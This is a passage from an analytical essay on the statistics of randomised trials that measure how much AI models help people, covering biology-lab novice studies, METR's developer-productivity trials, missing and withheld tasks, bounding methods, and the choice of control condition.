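To get more out of the data, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (An earlier summary by Active Site gives the figure as 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who completes the fourth step of a task has already completed the first three, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead at many steps. The researchers therefore also fitted a model that treats the furthest step each person reached as a single result. It gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

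They also pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines data with prior assumptions to give probabilities for different effect sizes. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks resemble one another, so the model pulls each noisy estimate towards the average, much as shrinkage does with teachers' scores. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was 86%.

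The pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, even though slightly fewer people in the AI group had completed them. This is because the model also uses results on single tasks, where successes were more common. That is a sensible way to handle sparse data, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded. It also assumes that AI has similar effects across tasks, which may be wrong, since AI could plausibly help people grow cells without helping them with cloning. The best guess from this trial is a modest benefit, but no benefit remains quite possible.

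### Being offered AI and using it

The lottery determined who had access to AI, but people with access could choose not to use it. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone in the groups the lottery gave them, including people who quit or ignored the AI, so it estimates the effect of offering access. A per-protocol analysis keeps only people who followed the plan, which in this trial mostly meant attending at least 35 sessions. It comes closer to the effect of using the AI as intended, but it can lose the comparability that the lottery created. If discouraged novices quit one group more often than the other, for example, the remaining groups will differ in more than their access to AI.

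For cell culture, the intention-to-treat comparison gives P = 0.059, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The per-protocol comparison, with 51 successes out of 64 in the AI group and 40 out of 64 in the internet group, gives P = 0.025. Selective quitting probably doesn't explain the difference, since the researchers excluded 13 people from one group and 12 from the other, and two of the excluded people in each group had succeeded. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. However, the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so the benefit is likely but not established.

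All but two people in the AI group used AI at least a little, and those two left within 48 hours. Four people in the internet group admitted to using it occasionally. The gap in use between the groups was therefore about 92 percentage points. Dividing the estimated effect on cell culture by 0.92, the correction used for pupils who switch classes, raises it only from 13.6 points to 14.8.

How much people used AI varied far more. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture. The researchers read this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success, but it is weak because the lottery did not determine how much each person used the AI, and a novice whose cells keep dying has more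 to ask about. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a strong relationship.

The models caused part of the difficulty, alongside the novices' lack of hands-on skill. In molecular cloning, the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to request the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift, although novices would still have to carry out the advice.

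### Large gains on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from about the same period. The study, by SecureBio and Scale AI, gave novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, all on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were right more than 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet.

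The paper describes the difference between 5% and 17% as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and 17% means odds of 17 to 83. The odds are about four times as high at 17% as at 5%, but accuracy is only 3.4 times as high.

The allocation was less rigorous than in the Active Site trial. Ten people without science backgrounds answered nearly all the questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own comparison. But alternation is predictable, and people who know which condition comes next may behave differently, for example by saving their effort. Another 47 people, with science backgrounds and some programming experience, did the longer tasks, usually one each. The paper says the researchers assigned their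 conditions at random.

Imperfect allocation probably can't explain gains this large across so many question sets. The small number of people is a bigger concern. The ten non-scientists gave roughly 400 answers, so the estimate is fairly precise for them, but other novices might use AI better or worse. They also earned an hourly wage with no reward for performance, so those without AI had little reason to persist with a hopeless question.

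The choice of outcome probably explains much of the contrast with Active Site. On a multiple-choice question, the AI can supply the answer and the novice only has to copy it. Models working alone often did better than novices with AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Much of the measured uplift therefore came from novices passing on the AI's answers, though they sometimes overruled them.

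The one exception among the eight sets of tasks, a long virology task, fits this explanation. People scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the AI had less to add.

To succeed in a laboratory, novices must carry out a plan as well as have a correct one. Suppose AI raises the share of novices with a correct plan from 20% to 70%, but only a tenth of those with a correct plan can carry it out. A study that grades plans would find a gain of 50 percentage points. A laboratory study would find success rising from 2% to 7%, a gain of 5 points that a trial with 77 people per group would usually fail to detect.

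Execution can't be the whole explanation, because success still rises 3.5-fold in this example, which is above the upper end of Active Site's interval. The wrong advice on cloning must also have hurt the AI group's results, and the internet group had eight weeks and unlimited attempts to find a workable plan without AI. For cell culture, the AI group's success rate could not have been many times higher than the internet group's, because 55% of the internet group succeeded.

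Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take up to an hour and a half on most of them.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found a similar effect on written work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which again confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% of the AI group did, making them 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

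Transformer also quotes the institute as finding in internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an AI model. Five of Active Site's novices completed the core tasks without an AI model, so this finding alone is not evidence of uplift.

### The Los Alamos pilot and the value of description

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure, five using the internet alone and five using the internet and ChatGPT. Three people in the ChatGPT group and one in the internet group finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group. A final test confirmed that three people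 with ChatGPT and two without had made the intended product.

If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable would still occur in 26% of random splits. Chance imbalance is a far greater problem with ten people than with 153. If four of the ten were unusually good with their hands, random assignment would put two of them in each group less than half the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, and this help may have made up for the lack of AI in the group without it.

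Romero-Severson and colleagues, who don't claim to have measured an effect, argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record the mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the AI. In preliminary work, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, which a count of successes would not have revealed.

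They also suggest a rule of thumb for the size of the AI group: one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the group should have about 100 people, which is meant to be enough to observe successes that occur about 1% of the time. This seems too few even for that purpose, because a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no successes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 300 people, and a single success wouldn't show that the AI had caused it.

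Description helps explain results, as the analysis of Active Site's transcripts shows, but it is less convincing as a substitute for measurement. People differ, which is why trials should randomise many of them, and a government or company can't learn from a record of mistakes how many more people succeed with AI. Active Site's trial was underpowered, but it showed that experts had overestimated what novices could do without AI. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey by Parry and colleagues lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, and nine raised them.

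The practical objection to such trials is their cost. An essay for METR by one of the trial's authors puts it at $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. The work was a greater difficulty than the money, taking a team of four more than a year. AI companies released four new frontier models during the trial. The essay proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the faster benchmark tests that companies run on each model.

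Repeating the trial at the same size could easily give another unclear answer. The forecasters expected a 7% success rate with AI in a 2026 repeat, which is five or six people. Researchers would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% with the same kind of one-sided test. Recent trials are much smaller. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial for the British institute that ended in January 2026, had 157 participants in total. A cheaper solution is to choose a main outcome that about half the control group can achieve, such as a single task or an intermediate step, though this would be further from the real threat.

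### Novices or experts

Some critics of the Active Site trial think novices are the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a new model should help them before it helps novices. Past attackers also had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had people with graduate degrees working in its biological programme, and the person behind the 2001 anthrax letters was probably a senior American biodefence researcher. A government that waits for novices to succeed in a trial may recognise the danger years late.

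The usual argument for testing novices is that there are far more of them than experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a large scale if they could. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. On these assumptions, the two groups would pose the same total risk if a dangerous expert were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a dangerous novice. The ratio may well be that high today, when novices have almost no chance of success, but it would fall below 1,500 if AI gave them a real chance. Trials with novices are therefore useful for detecting a large increase in the number of possible attackers, but they provide poor early warning.

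Almost all the evidence on trained people comes from written work. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. AI access raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. That year, RAND also found that AI access had no significant effect on the quality of attack plans.

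Later results from Anthropic were more positive. With Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, experts did about twice as well on a virus protocol as with the internet alone. In the company's 2026 trials for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, although even the best plans were not fully workable. These trials involved both newer models and expert users, so it isn't clear how much expertise contributed.

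As of mid-2026, no public laboratory trial seems to have included anyone above novice level. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence, because better advice is most likely to lead to results for people who already have the manual skills. The METR essay also calls for trials with experts but says they would probably be harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

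Experts also vary more than novices, so a simple comparison of two groups would need many of them. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. If the same person's results on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, 25 experts in a crossover trial give as precise an estimate as 100 divided into two groups. However, experts who use AI first may learn something from it that helps them on the second task, and the comparison would then understate the uplift.

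## Randomised trials of AI assistance in software development

METR has run two trials that randomised tasks rather than programmers, so each programmer worked on some tasks with AI and others without it. The first found that AI slowed programmers down. The second had problems because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

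Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. (METR's later summaries sometimes give 20%.) The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had reduced it by 20%.

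The raw difference in average times was 34%. It was larger mainly because the coin happened to allow AI on harder tasks. The developers had forecast that the AI tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, and the other tasks 106 minutes. The researchers adjusted for this with a regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $F_i$ is the forecast of how long the task would take without AI. The percentage change in time is $e^{\beta} - 1$. The forecast works like a pre-test, except that it measures the task as well as the person. It was fairly good, and its correlation with the actual times of the no-AI tasks was 0.59.

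Earlier trials had mostly found that AI speeds programmers up. Becker and colleagues cite speed-ups of 56% and 21% on tasks that researchers made up, such as writing a basic web server. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of programmers' productivity, of which 10 were randomised trials and half took place in laboratories. METR's developers were experts working on their own projects, where they had less to gain from AI. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. The result is good evidence about how the tools of early 2025 affected such developers, but those tools are long out of date.

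### Why randomise tasks within a person

Suppose METR had instead given AI to eight of the 16 developers for all their work. Suppose also that half the developers need one hour for a typical task, the other half need two, and AI makes no difference. If five of the fast developers are assigned to the AI group and three to the other group, the averages are 1.375 and 1.625 hours, so AI appears to cut task time by 15%. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen 62% of the time.

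When the coin decides task by task, the analyst can compare a fast developer's AI tasks with the same developer's other tasks. If $a$ is the developer's usual time on the log scale, the comparison is

$$(a + \beta) - a = \beta$$

The developer's skill, experience and typing speed are part of $a$, so they cancel out. The remaining error comes from which tasks happen to get AI, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. METR's main regression adjusts for most of the differences between developers through their forecasts, since slow developers forecast longer times. A version that compared each developer only with themselves gave a similar result.

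Randomising which of a developer's tasks get AI doesn't make the developers in the trial representative. AI may help one developer and hinder another, and three quarters of METR's developers were slower with it. When Becker and colleagues accounted for chance in which developers took part, as well as in which tasks got AI, the confidence interval became somewhat wider.

One task can also affect another. The developers could do their tasks in any order. If they did the no-AI tasks while fresh and left the AI tasks for the evening, AI would look worse than it was. None of them reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't rule it out.

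### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Some of the new projects were smaller and less mature. METR now paid developers $50 an hour.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
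| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial are speed-ups, but neither is distinguishable from zero. METR (2026) called the data an unreliable signal and thought the true speed-up was probably larger. METR was more confident in its *Progress Report* (2026), which described the new data as suggesting that recent models cause "material acceleration". The estimates alone are too imprecise to support that claim, so it depends on what developers told METR about the work that was missing from the trial.

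### Developers who declined and tasks they withheld

A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. This figure does not show what share of tasks was missing. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A participant in the first trial later described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, so the problem was not entirely new.

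This is selection on gains, and it happens before the coin toss. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take the same time without AI. AI would cut the time by 10% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30, which is an average of 25%. The developer withholds 20 of the high-gain tasks, so the trial includes 70 tasks with a gain of 10% and ten with a gain of 60%:

$$\frac{70 \times 10\% + 10 \times 60\%}{80} = 16.25\%$$

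The estimate of 16.25% is correct for those 80 tasks, because the coin flip still assigns them at random, but it is wrong for the developer's work as a whole. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would reduce the uncertainty around 16.25% but give no information about the 20 missing tasks.

To get back to the average for all 100 tasks, we would need to know the share withheld, $w$, and the gain on the withheld tasks:

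$$\text{average gain} = (1 - w) \times \text{gain in the trial} + w \times \text{gain on withheld tasks}$$

In the example, the average gain is 0.8 × 16.25% + 0.2 × 60% = 25%. METR doesn't know what share of tasks the developers in its own trial withheld, or how much time AI would have saved on them. If the new developers withheld a fifth of their tasks, and AI would have cut the time on those by 60%, their average gain would be about 15% instead of 4%. If the withheld tasks were no different from the rest, it would still be 4%.

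Developers withheld tasks because they expected large gains from AI, and the first trial had shown that their expectations were far too high. However, they were better at predicting which tasks would gain more than how large the gains would be. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings (a third or more), and the slowdown was larger where they had forecast smaller savings. So the withheld tasks probably had larger gains than the submitted ones, though perhaps not as large as the developers expected.

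An outside reanalysis of METR's released data suggests the same. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole second trial, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This is weak evidence, since the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and didn't try to quantify the uncertainty. Long tasks are also more likely to meet the cut-off, even though an hour may be a small percentage of the time they take.

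The reanalysis then estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones would have had gains near the top of the range in the data. This estimate is useful as an illustration, but the true figure could be higher or lower. The highest estimate for any single developer was 25%, whereas a task that takes two hours instead of 20 has a gain of 90%. If developers withheld many such tasks, the tasks they submitted are a poor guide to the gains on those they withheld.

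### The pay cut

METR thinks that developers became choosier about which tasks they submitted mainly because they expected more from AI, but that lower pay probably contributed. A pay cut can especially discourage developers from submitting tasks on which AI saves a lot of time. Suppose a developer values their time at $100 an hour and has a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. If they submit it, they have an equal chance of doing it with or without AI, so it takes 11 hours on average. That is nine hours more than if they had kept it out of the trial and used AI, and those hours are worth $900 to them. At $50 an hour, the trial would pay them $550 on average, which is too little to make up for the lost time. At $150 an hour, it would pay $1,650, and submitting the task would be worthwhile.

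A task that takes 2 hours with AI and 2.5 without is worth submitting at either pay rate, because METR is paying for work that the developer would have done anyway. At the lower rate, developers therefore still submit tasks on which AI makes little difference, but withhold those on which it makes a big one. Pay, tools and expectations all changed between the two trials, so the data can't show how much each contributed.

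### Tasks abandoned after the coin toss

Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of theirs. This is a different kind of problem because random assignment had already made the two groups of tasks alike, and abandoning some tasks makes the groups different again.

Suppose AI cuts the time every task takes by 25%. Easy tasks take 2 hours without AI and 1.5 with it, and hard tasks take 6 hours without and 4.5 with. In a trial, the AI group and the no-AI group each get 25 easy tasks and 25 hard ones. If developers finish them all, the average task takes 4 hours without AI and 3 with it, so the trial gives the correct estimate of a 25% saving.

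If they abandon 15 of the hard no-AI tasks, the remaining 35 no-AI tasks take an average of 3.14 hours, so AI appears to save only 4.5%. If they abandon 20, the average falls to 2.67 hours and AI appears to make tasks take 12.5% longer. AI saves 25% on every task, so neither figure is correct for any set of tasks.

Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would remove much of this bias if the developers had known in advance which tasks were hard, but it wouldn't help with tasks that proved hard only once work began.

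The first trial lost some tasks too. Developers failed to finish seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks, and deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task had proved too hard. They completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. If all 24 dropped tasks had been no-AI tasks, the original assignment would have been almost even, with 142 AI tasks and 141 no-AI tasks. The trial would then probably have overstated the slowdown, because the hardest no-AI tasks would be missing.

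That may well be a coincidence. Becker and colleagues reviewed the dropped tasks and concluded that random assignment had not influenced the decision to drop them. Among developers who left no tasks unfinished by accident, the slowdown was 21%, close to the overall result. Still, researchers should report how many tasks each group lost, and why.

### Putting bounds on the effect

When outcomes are missing after randomisation, an analyst can calculate how small or large the effect could be by assigning the missing outcomes their least and most favourable possible values.

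Bounding the effect of AI when some outcomes are missing is easiest if each outcome is a success or a failure. Suppose each group has 100 tasks with a four-hour deadline. Developers with AI finish 70 on time. Those without AI finish 50 on time and 30 late, and abandon 20. Had they persisted, they could have finished anywhere from none to all of those 20 on time, so the success rate without AI is between 50% and 70%. The effect of AI is therefore between 0 and 20 percentage points, before allowing for chance. The width of this range equals the share of outcomes missing from the no-AI group. Any missing from the AI group would widen it by their share of that group.

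Times are harder to bound, because an abandoned task could have taken any length of time, so the analyst has to assume a limit. In the example where developers abandon 15 hard no-AI tasks, if no task could take less than one hour or more than eight, the no-AI average is between 2.5 and 4.6 hours. The AI group's average is 3 hours, so AI could make tasks take anything from 35% less time to 20% longer. This range includes the true saving of 25%, but also a substantial slowdown.

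The range narrows if we make the plausible assumption that the abandoned tasks would have taken at least as long, on average, as the completed ones. The no-AI average is then at least 3.14 hours, and AI reduces the average time by between 4.5% and 35%. An analyst could defend this assumption on the grounds that developers usually abandon tasks because they are hard, though they abandon some because the task has become pointless.

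The economist David Lee proposed another approach, which avoids guessing the missing times. It assumes that developers would finish with AI any task they would finish without it. In the example, developers completed 70% of the no-AI tasks and all 50 of the AI tasks. So 35 of the AI tasks (70%) are comparable with the completed no-AI tasks, but we don't know which 35. If they are the fastest 35, they average 2.36 hours and AI saves 25% of the time. If they are the slowest 35, they average 3.64 hours and AI makes tasks take 16% longer. The true effect in this example is at one end of the range because developers abandoned only hard tasks. The bounds apply only to tasks that developers would finish with or without AI.

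Becker and colleagues checked whether missing data could explain the slowdown they found with AI. For 27 tasks, nobody had reviewed the new code by the end of the trial, so the time developers would have spent on corrections was missing. The researchers first assumed an hour for each of these tasks done with AI and nothing for those done without, then the reverse. These assumptions are extreme, since corrections took an average of only 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. The estimated slowdown was 14% under one assumption and 23% under the other, so the missing reviews can't account for it.

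METR could calculate bounds like these for the abandoned tasks in the second trial. The withheld tasks are harder to bound because nobody recorded how many there were. If METR had asked developers to list every task they considered, with a forecast for each, it would at least know the share withheld and the gains developers expected.

### How this differs from sorting pupils

Principals and developers both act on private knowledge. What principals know influences which teacher a pupil gets, so two teachers' classes may differ from the start.

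In METR's trials, developers' knowledge of their tasks influences which ones enter the trial, but those tasks are then randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The tasks in the two groups would therefore have taken equally long on average without AI. Withholding tasks does not bias the comparison within the trial, but it does bias the estimate when someone applies it to tasks outside the trial.

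Adjusting for earlier scores removes much of the bias from sorting pupils, but adjusting for forecasts cannot correct for tasks that developers kept out of the trial. A placebo test would not reveal the missing tasks either, because random assignment would make the remaining AI and no-AI tasks similar on every characteristic, however many tasks the developers had withheld.

Abandoned tasks create a problem more like the one in schools, because they leave the researchers comparing unlike groups. Comparing the forecasts for completed tasks in each group might reveal this bias.

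The bias also differs in direction. If one teacher gets more than a fair share of easy pupils, other teachers must get fewer, so sorting raises some scores and lowers others. Developers who withhold the tasks with the largest gains all push the estimate down, which is why METR called its estimate a likely lower bound. That label fits the effect on all of a developer's work, but the bound isn't strict, because chance or some other flaw could have made the estimate too high.

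### Timing work when agents run in parallel

Coding agents made it harder to measure how long a task takes, because elapsed time and the developer's working time can differ. Suppose a task would take a developer 60 minutes without AI. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes giving instructions, leaves it to work for 60 minutes, and then spends 20 minutes checking the result. The task takes 90 minutes of elapsed time, 50% more than without AI, but only 30 minutes of the developer's attention, 50% less.

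If the developer finishes another 60-minute task by hand while the agent works, the two tasks take 90 minutes instead of 120. That is an overall saving of 25%, which neither way of timing the first task gives. Some of METR's developers worked like this and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Timing was less of a problem in the first trial, where screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and the developers' own reports for the same tasks gave 24%.

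Counting overlapping work only once would help. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides the day into 10-minute windows and counts each window in which the person typed a message to any agent, so someone who instructs three agents in the same window is credited with 10 minutes, not 30. But this method misses the time when a developer spends half an hour reading code without typing anything to an agent. It also measures a person's time per day, and doesn't show how to divide that time between tasks with and without AI.

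Parallel work can also undermine randomisation by task. A no-AI task may take longer because the developer keeps stopping to check on an agent working on another task. The comparison then counts a delay caused by AI use as time needed to work without AI. If developers routinely work on several tasks at once, it would make more sense to randomise by day or week and measure how much they finish.

Completion time also doesn't measure differences in the work itself. Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work, such as the code or the amount of documentation or tests, depended on whether they could use AI. Some also attempted different kinds of tasks with agents. If AI made the tests better or worse but left the time unchanged, the trial would record no effect.

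### Possible redesigns

METR proposed six approaches for future work, three of which would keep random assignment. The others (observational data, questionnaires and tests of agents working alone) are not randomised trials of uplift.

The simplest fix is a shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay. More people will accept a week without AI than several months, and higher pay should bring in some of the tasks that developers withheld at $50 an hour. If tasks take two hours on average, as in the first trial, returning to $150 an hour for 800 tasks would cost about $160,000 more. That seems worth paying to save a trial of this size, but money may not persuade the heaviest AI users, whose work is perhaps the most interesting.

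METR could instead randomise developers, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then withhold a task because it might be randomly assigned to be done without AI. But the possibility of having to do everything without AI would deter even more developers, and the estimate would again depend on which people landed in each group. Each developer in the second trial submitted about 14 tasks, so even if lasting differences between developers made up only 5% of the variation left after adjusting for forecasts, 800 tasks would provide only as much information as about 480 independent ones.

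The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested phased rollouts, in which everyone eventually gets the AI but at different times. This would make a new tool easier to study, since nobody has to go without it permanently. But a phased rollout can't measure the effect of tools that developers already use every day.

A third design gives everyone the same task, so developers cannot choose what to submit. METR has since tried this in a pilot that compared two AI models. But researchers must then invent or select the task, and METR's first trial used developers' own work because artificial tasks can be misleading. People may still refuse to take part, or give up halfway, if they have to work without AI.

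As a compromise, METR could draw tasks at random from each project's list of open issues. Developers would still work on real code, but they couldn't withhold the tasks they dreaded doing by hand. They would probably abandon more of those tasks instead, but this would still be an improvement because METR would know how many tasks were missing from each group and could calculate bounds.

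## What the comparison group is allowed to use

An uplift estimate depends on the control condition as much as on the AI system. Suppose a charity worker has to write a page on which services people use most, based on 400 questionnaires. With a new AI model, this takes 30 minutes. The table gives invented times for doing the same job in other ways.

| Control condition | Time | Speed-up from the new model | Minutes saved |
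|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, paper and a calculator | 10 hours | 20 times | 570 |
| Computer and internet, no AI | 2 hours | 4 times | 90 |
| Older AI model | 45 minutes | 1.5 times | 15 |
| Help from a statistician | 24 minutes | 0.8 times | −6 |

The same model makes the worker 20 times faster or slightly slower, depending on the row. A charity deciding whether to pay for an upgrade needs the third row, and one deciding whether it still needs a statistician needs the fourth. A safety team worried about attackers usually needs the second, because attackers already have the internet. Active Site also gave its control group the internet. Hardly anyone needs the first row, which mixes the benefit of AI with that of spreadsheets.

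Control conditions in real studies vary about as much as those in the table. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described control groups with basic internet search, with other software, and with human experts to consult. Two trials of the same model can therefore report very different uplift without contradicting each other, and readers need to know the control condition to interpret either number.

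### The average teacher

In value-added research, the control condition is another teacher. According to Koedel and colleagues, standard software measures every teacher against one arbitrarily chosen colleague, and some researchers instead force the scores to sum to zero, so that each teacher is compared with the average. Neither choice can reveal what pupils would learn with no teacher at all. If $c$ is the part of a pupil's learning that any teacher would have produced, and $\mu_j$ is what teacher $j$ adds to it, then

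$$(\mu_j + c) - (\bar{\mu} + c) = \mu_j - \bar{\mu}$$

The $c$ drops out, whether it is 5 points or 50.

A teacher's score also depends on which teachers go into the average. Suppose a teacher's true effect is 4 points above the district average, but she works in a school whose teachers average 6 points above it. She scores +4 against the district average but −2 against her school's. Many analysts prefer to compare teachers within schools because this removes differences between neighbourhoods, but it makes an excellent school's weaker teachers look bad.

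### METR's fixed-task pilot

METR's November 2026 pilot used an older AI model, Opus 4.6, as the control condition. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

The 1.8 figure is a ratio of times, so it doesn't mean that people with Fable 5 produced 1.8 times as much. Speeding up a script often brings large improvements early and small ones later. Suppose the Opus group had made the script 3 times as fast after 4.4 hours and 3.3 times as fast after eight. The Fable group, reaching 3.3 after 4.4 hours, would be only 10% ahead at that point, but the ratio of times would still be 1.8. The ratio could also have been quite different if METR had asked how long people took to reach the Opus group's two-hour result.

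The clock counted only active human time, so the speed-up in elapsed hours could be higher or lower than 1.8.

METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its research posts and does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole organisation. The pilot used a single task, so it can't show how much the speed-up varies between kinds of research. A computer can measure a script's running time exactly, and AI companies can most easily train models on work that a computer can check. The gain is therefore probably smaller on vaguer research problems, though the pilot provides no evidence on this.

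### Multiplying one estimate by another

Suppose an earlier study had found that people with Opus 4.6 worked 1.5 times as fast as people without AI. It is tempting to conclude that Fable 5 makes people 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast as they would be unaided. With $T$ for the time a task takes, the calculation is

$$\frac{T_{\text{no AI}}}{T_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{T_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{new}}} = \frac{T_{\text{no AI}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

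The two $T_{\text{old}}$ terms cancel only if both refer to the same kind of people doing the same task to the same standard and using the older model in the same way.

Different tasks can make the product badly wrong. Suppose the first study timed people writing code and the second timed them finding bugs, and the true times in minutes are as follows:

| | No AI | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
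| Writing code | 60 | 40 | 36 |
| Finding bugs | 60 | 54 | 30 |

The first study finds 60/40 = 1.5 and the second finds 54/30 = 1.8. The product is again 2.7, but the new model's true speed-up over no AI is 1.7 for writing and 2.0 for finding bugs. The product is too high for both tasks because each study happened to use the task on which its model made the larger advance. If the studies had swapped tasks, each would have found a speed-up of 1.1, and the product of about 1.2 would have been too low for both tasks.

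A change in working method causes a different error. Suppose people in the first study took 60 minutes without AI and 40 with the old model. By the second study, people have learned to use the old model better and need only 36 minutes with it and 20 with the new one. The two studies again find speedups of 1.5 and 1.8, which multiply to 2.7, but the total speedup is 60/20 = 3. The product leaves out the gain from 40 minutes to 36, which came from practice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that even the same participants would perform differently six months later, because they would be more used to language models.

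Noise also accumulates when the estimates are multiplied. If each estimate has a 95% interval that runs from the estimate divided by 1.3 to the estimate multiplied by 1.3, and their errors are independent, the product of 2.7 has a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 3.9.

Value-added researchers face the same problem when they compare teachers who have never worked in the same school. Suppose Ms Clark outscored Mr Davis by 3 points when both taught at one school. Davis then moved to another school, where he outscored Ms Evans by 2. Adding the differences puts Clark 5 points ahead of Evans, provided Davis was equally effective in both schools. That assumption may not hold, since a teacher may well do better or worse in a new school. Davis corresponds to Opus 4.6 in this example. Koedel and colleagues explain that a model restricted to comparisons within schools can rank a whole district through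 such links if enough teachers move, but they warn that indirect comparisons can be much less precise than direct ones.

The safest way to learn the total is to run one trial that randomly assigns no AI, the old model or the new model on the same tasks. That requires some people to work without AI, which many now refuse to do. Without such a trial, a product such as 2.7 is a rough guess and should be reported with its assumptions. METR's 1.8 is especially unsuitable for multiplication because it concerns the time needed to match someone else's eight-hour result, while most other studies measure the time to finish ordinary tasks.

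### When the control group uses AI too

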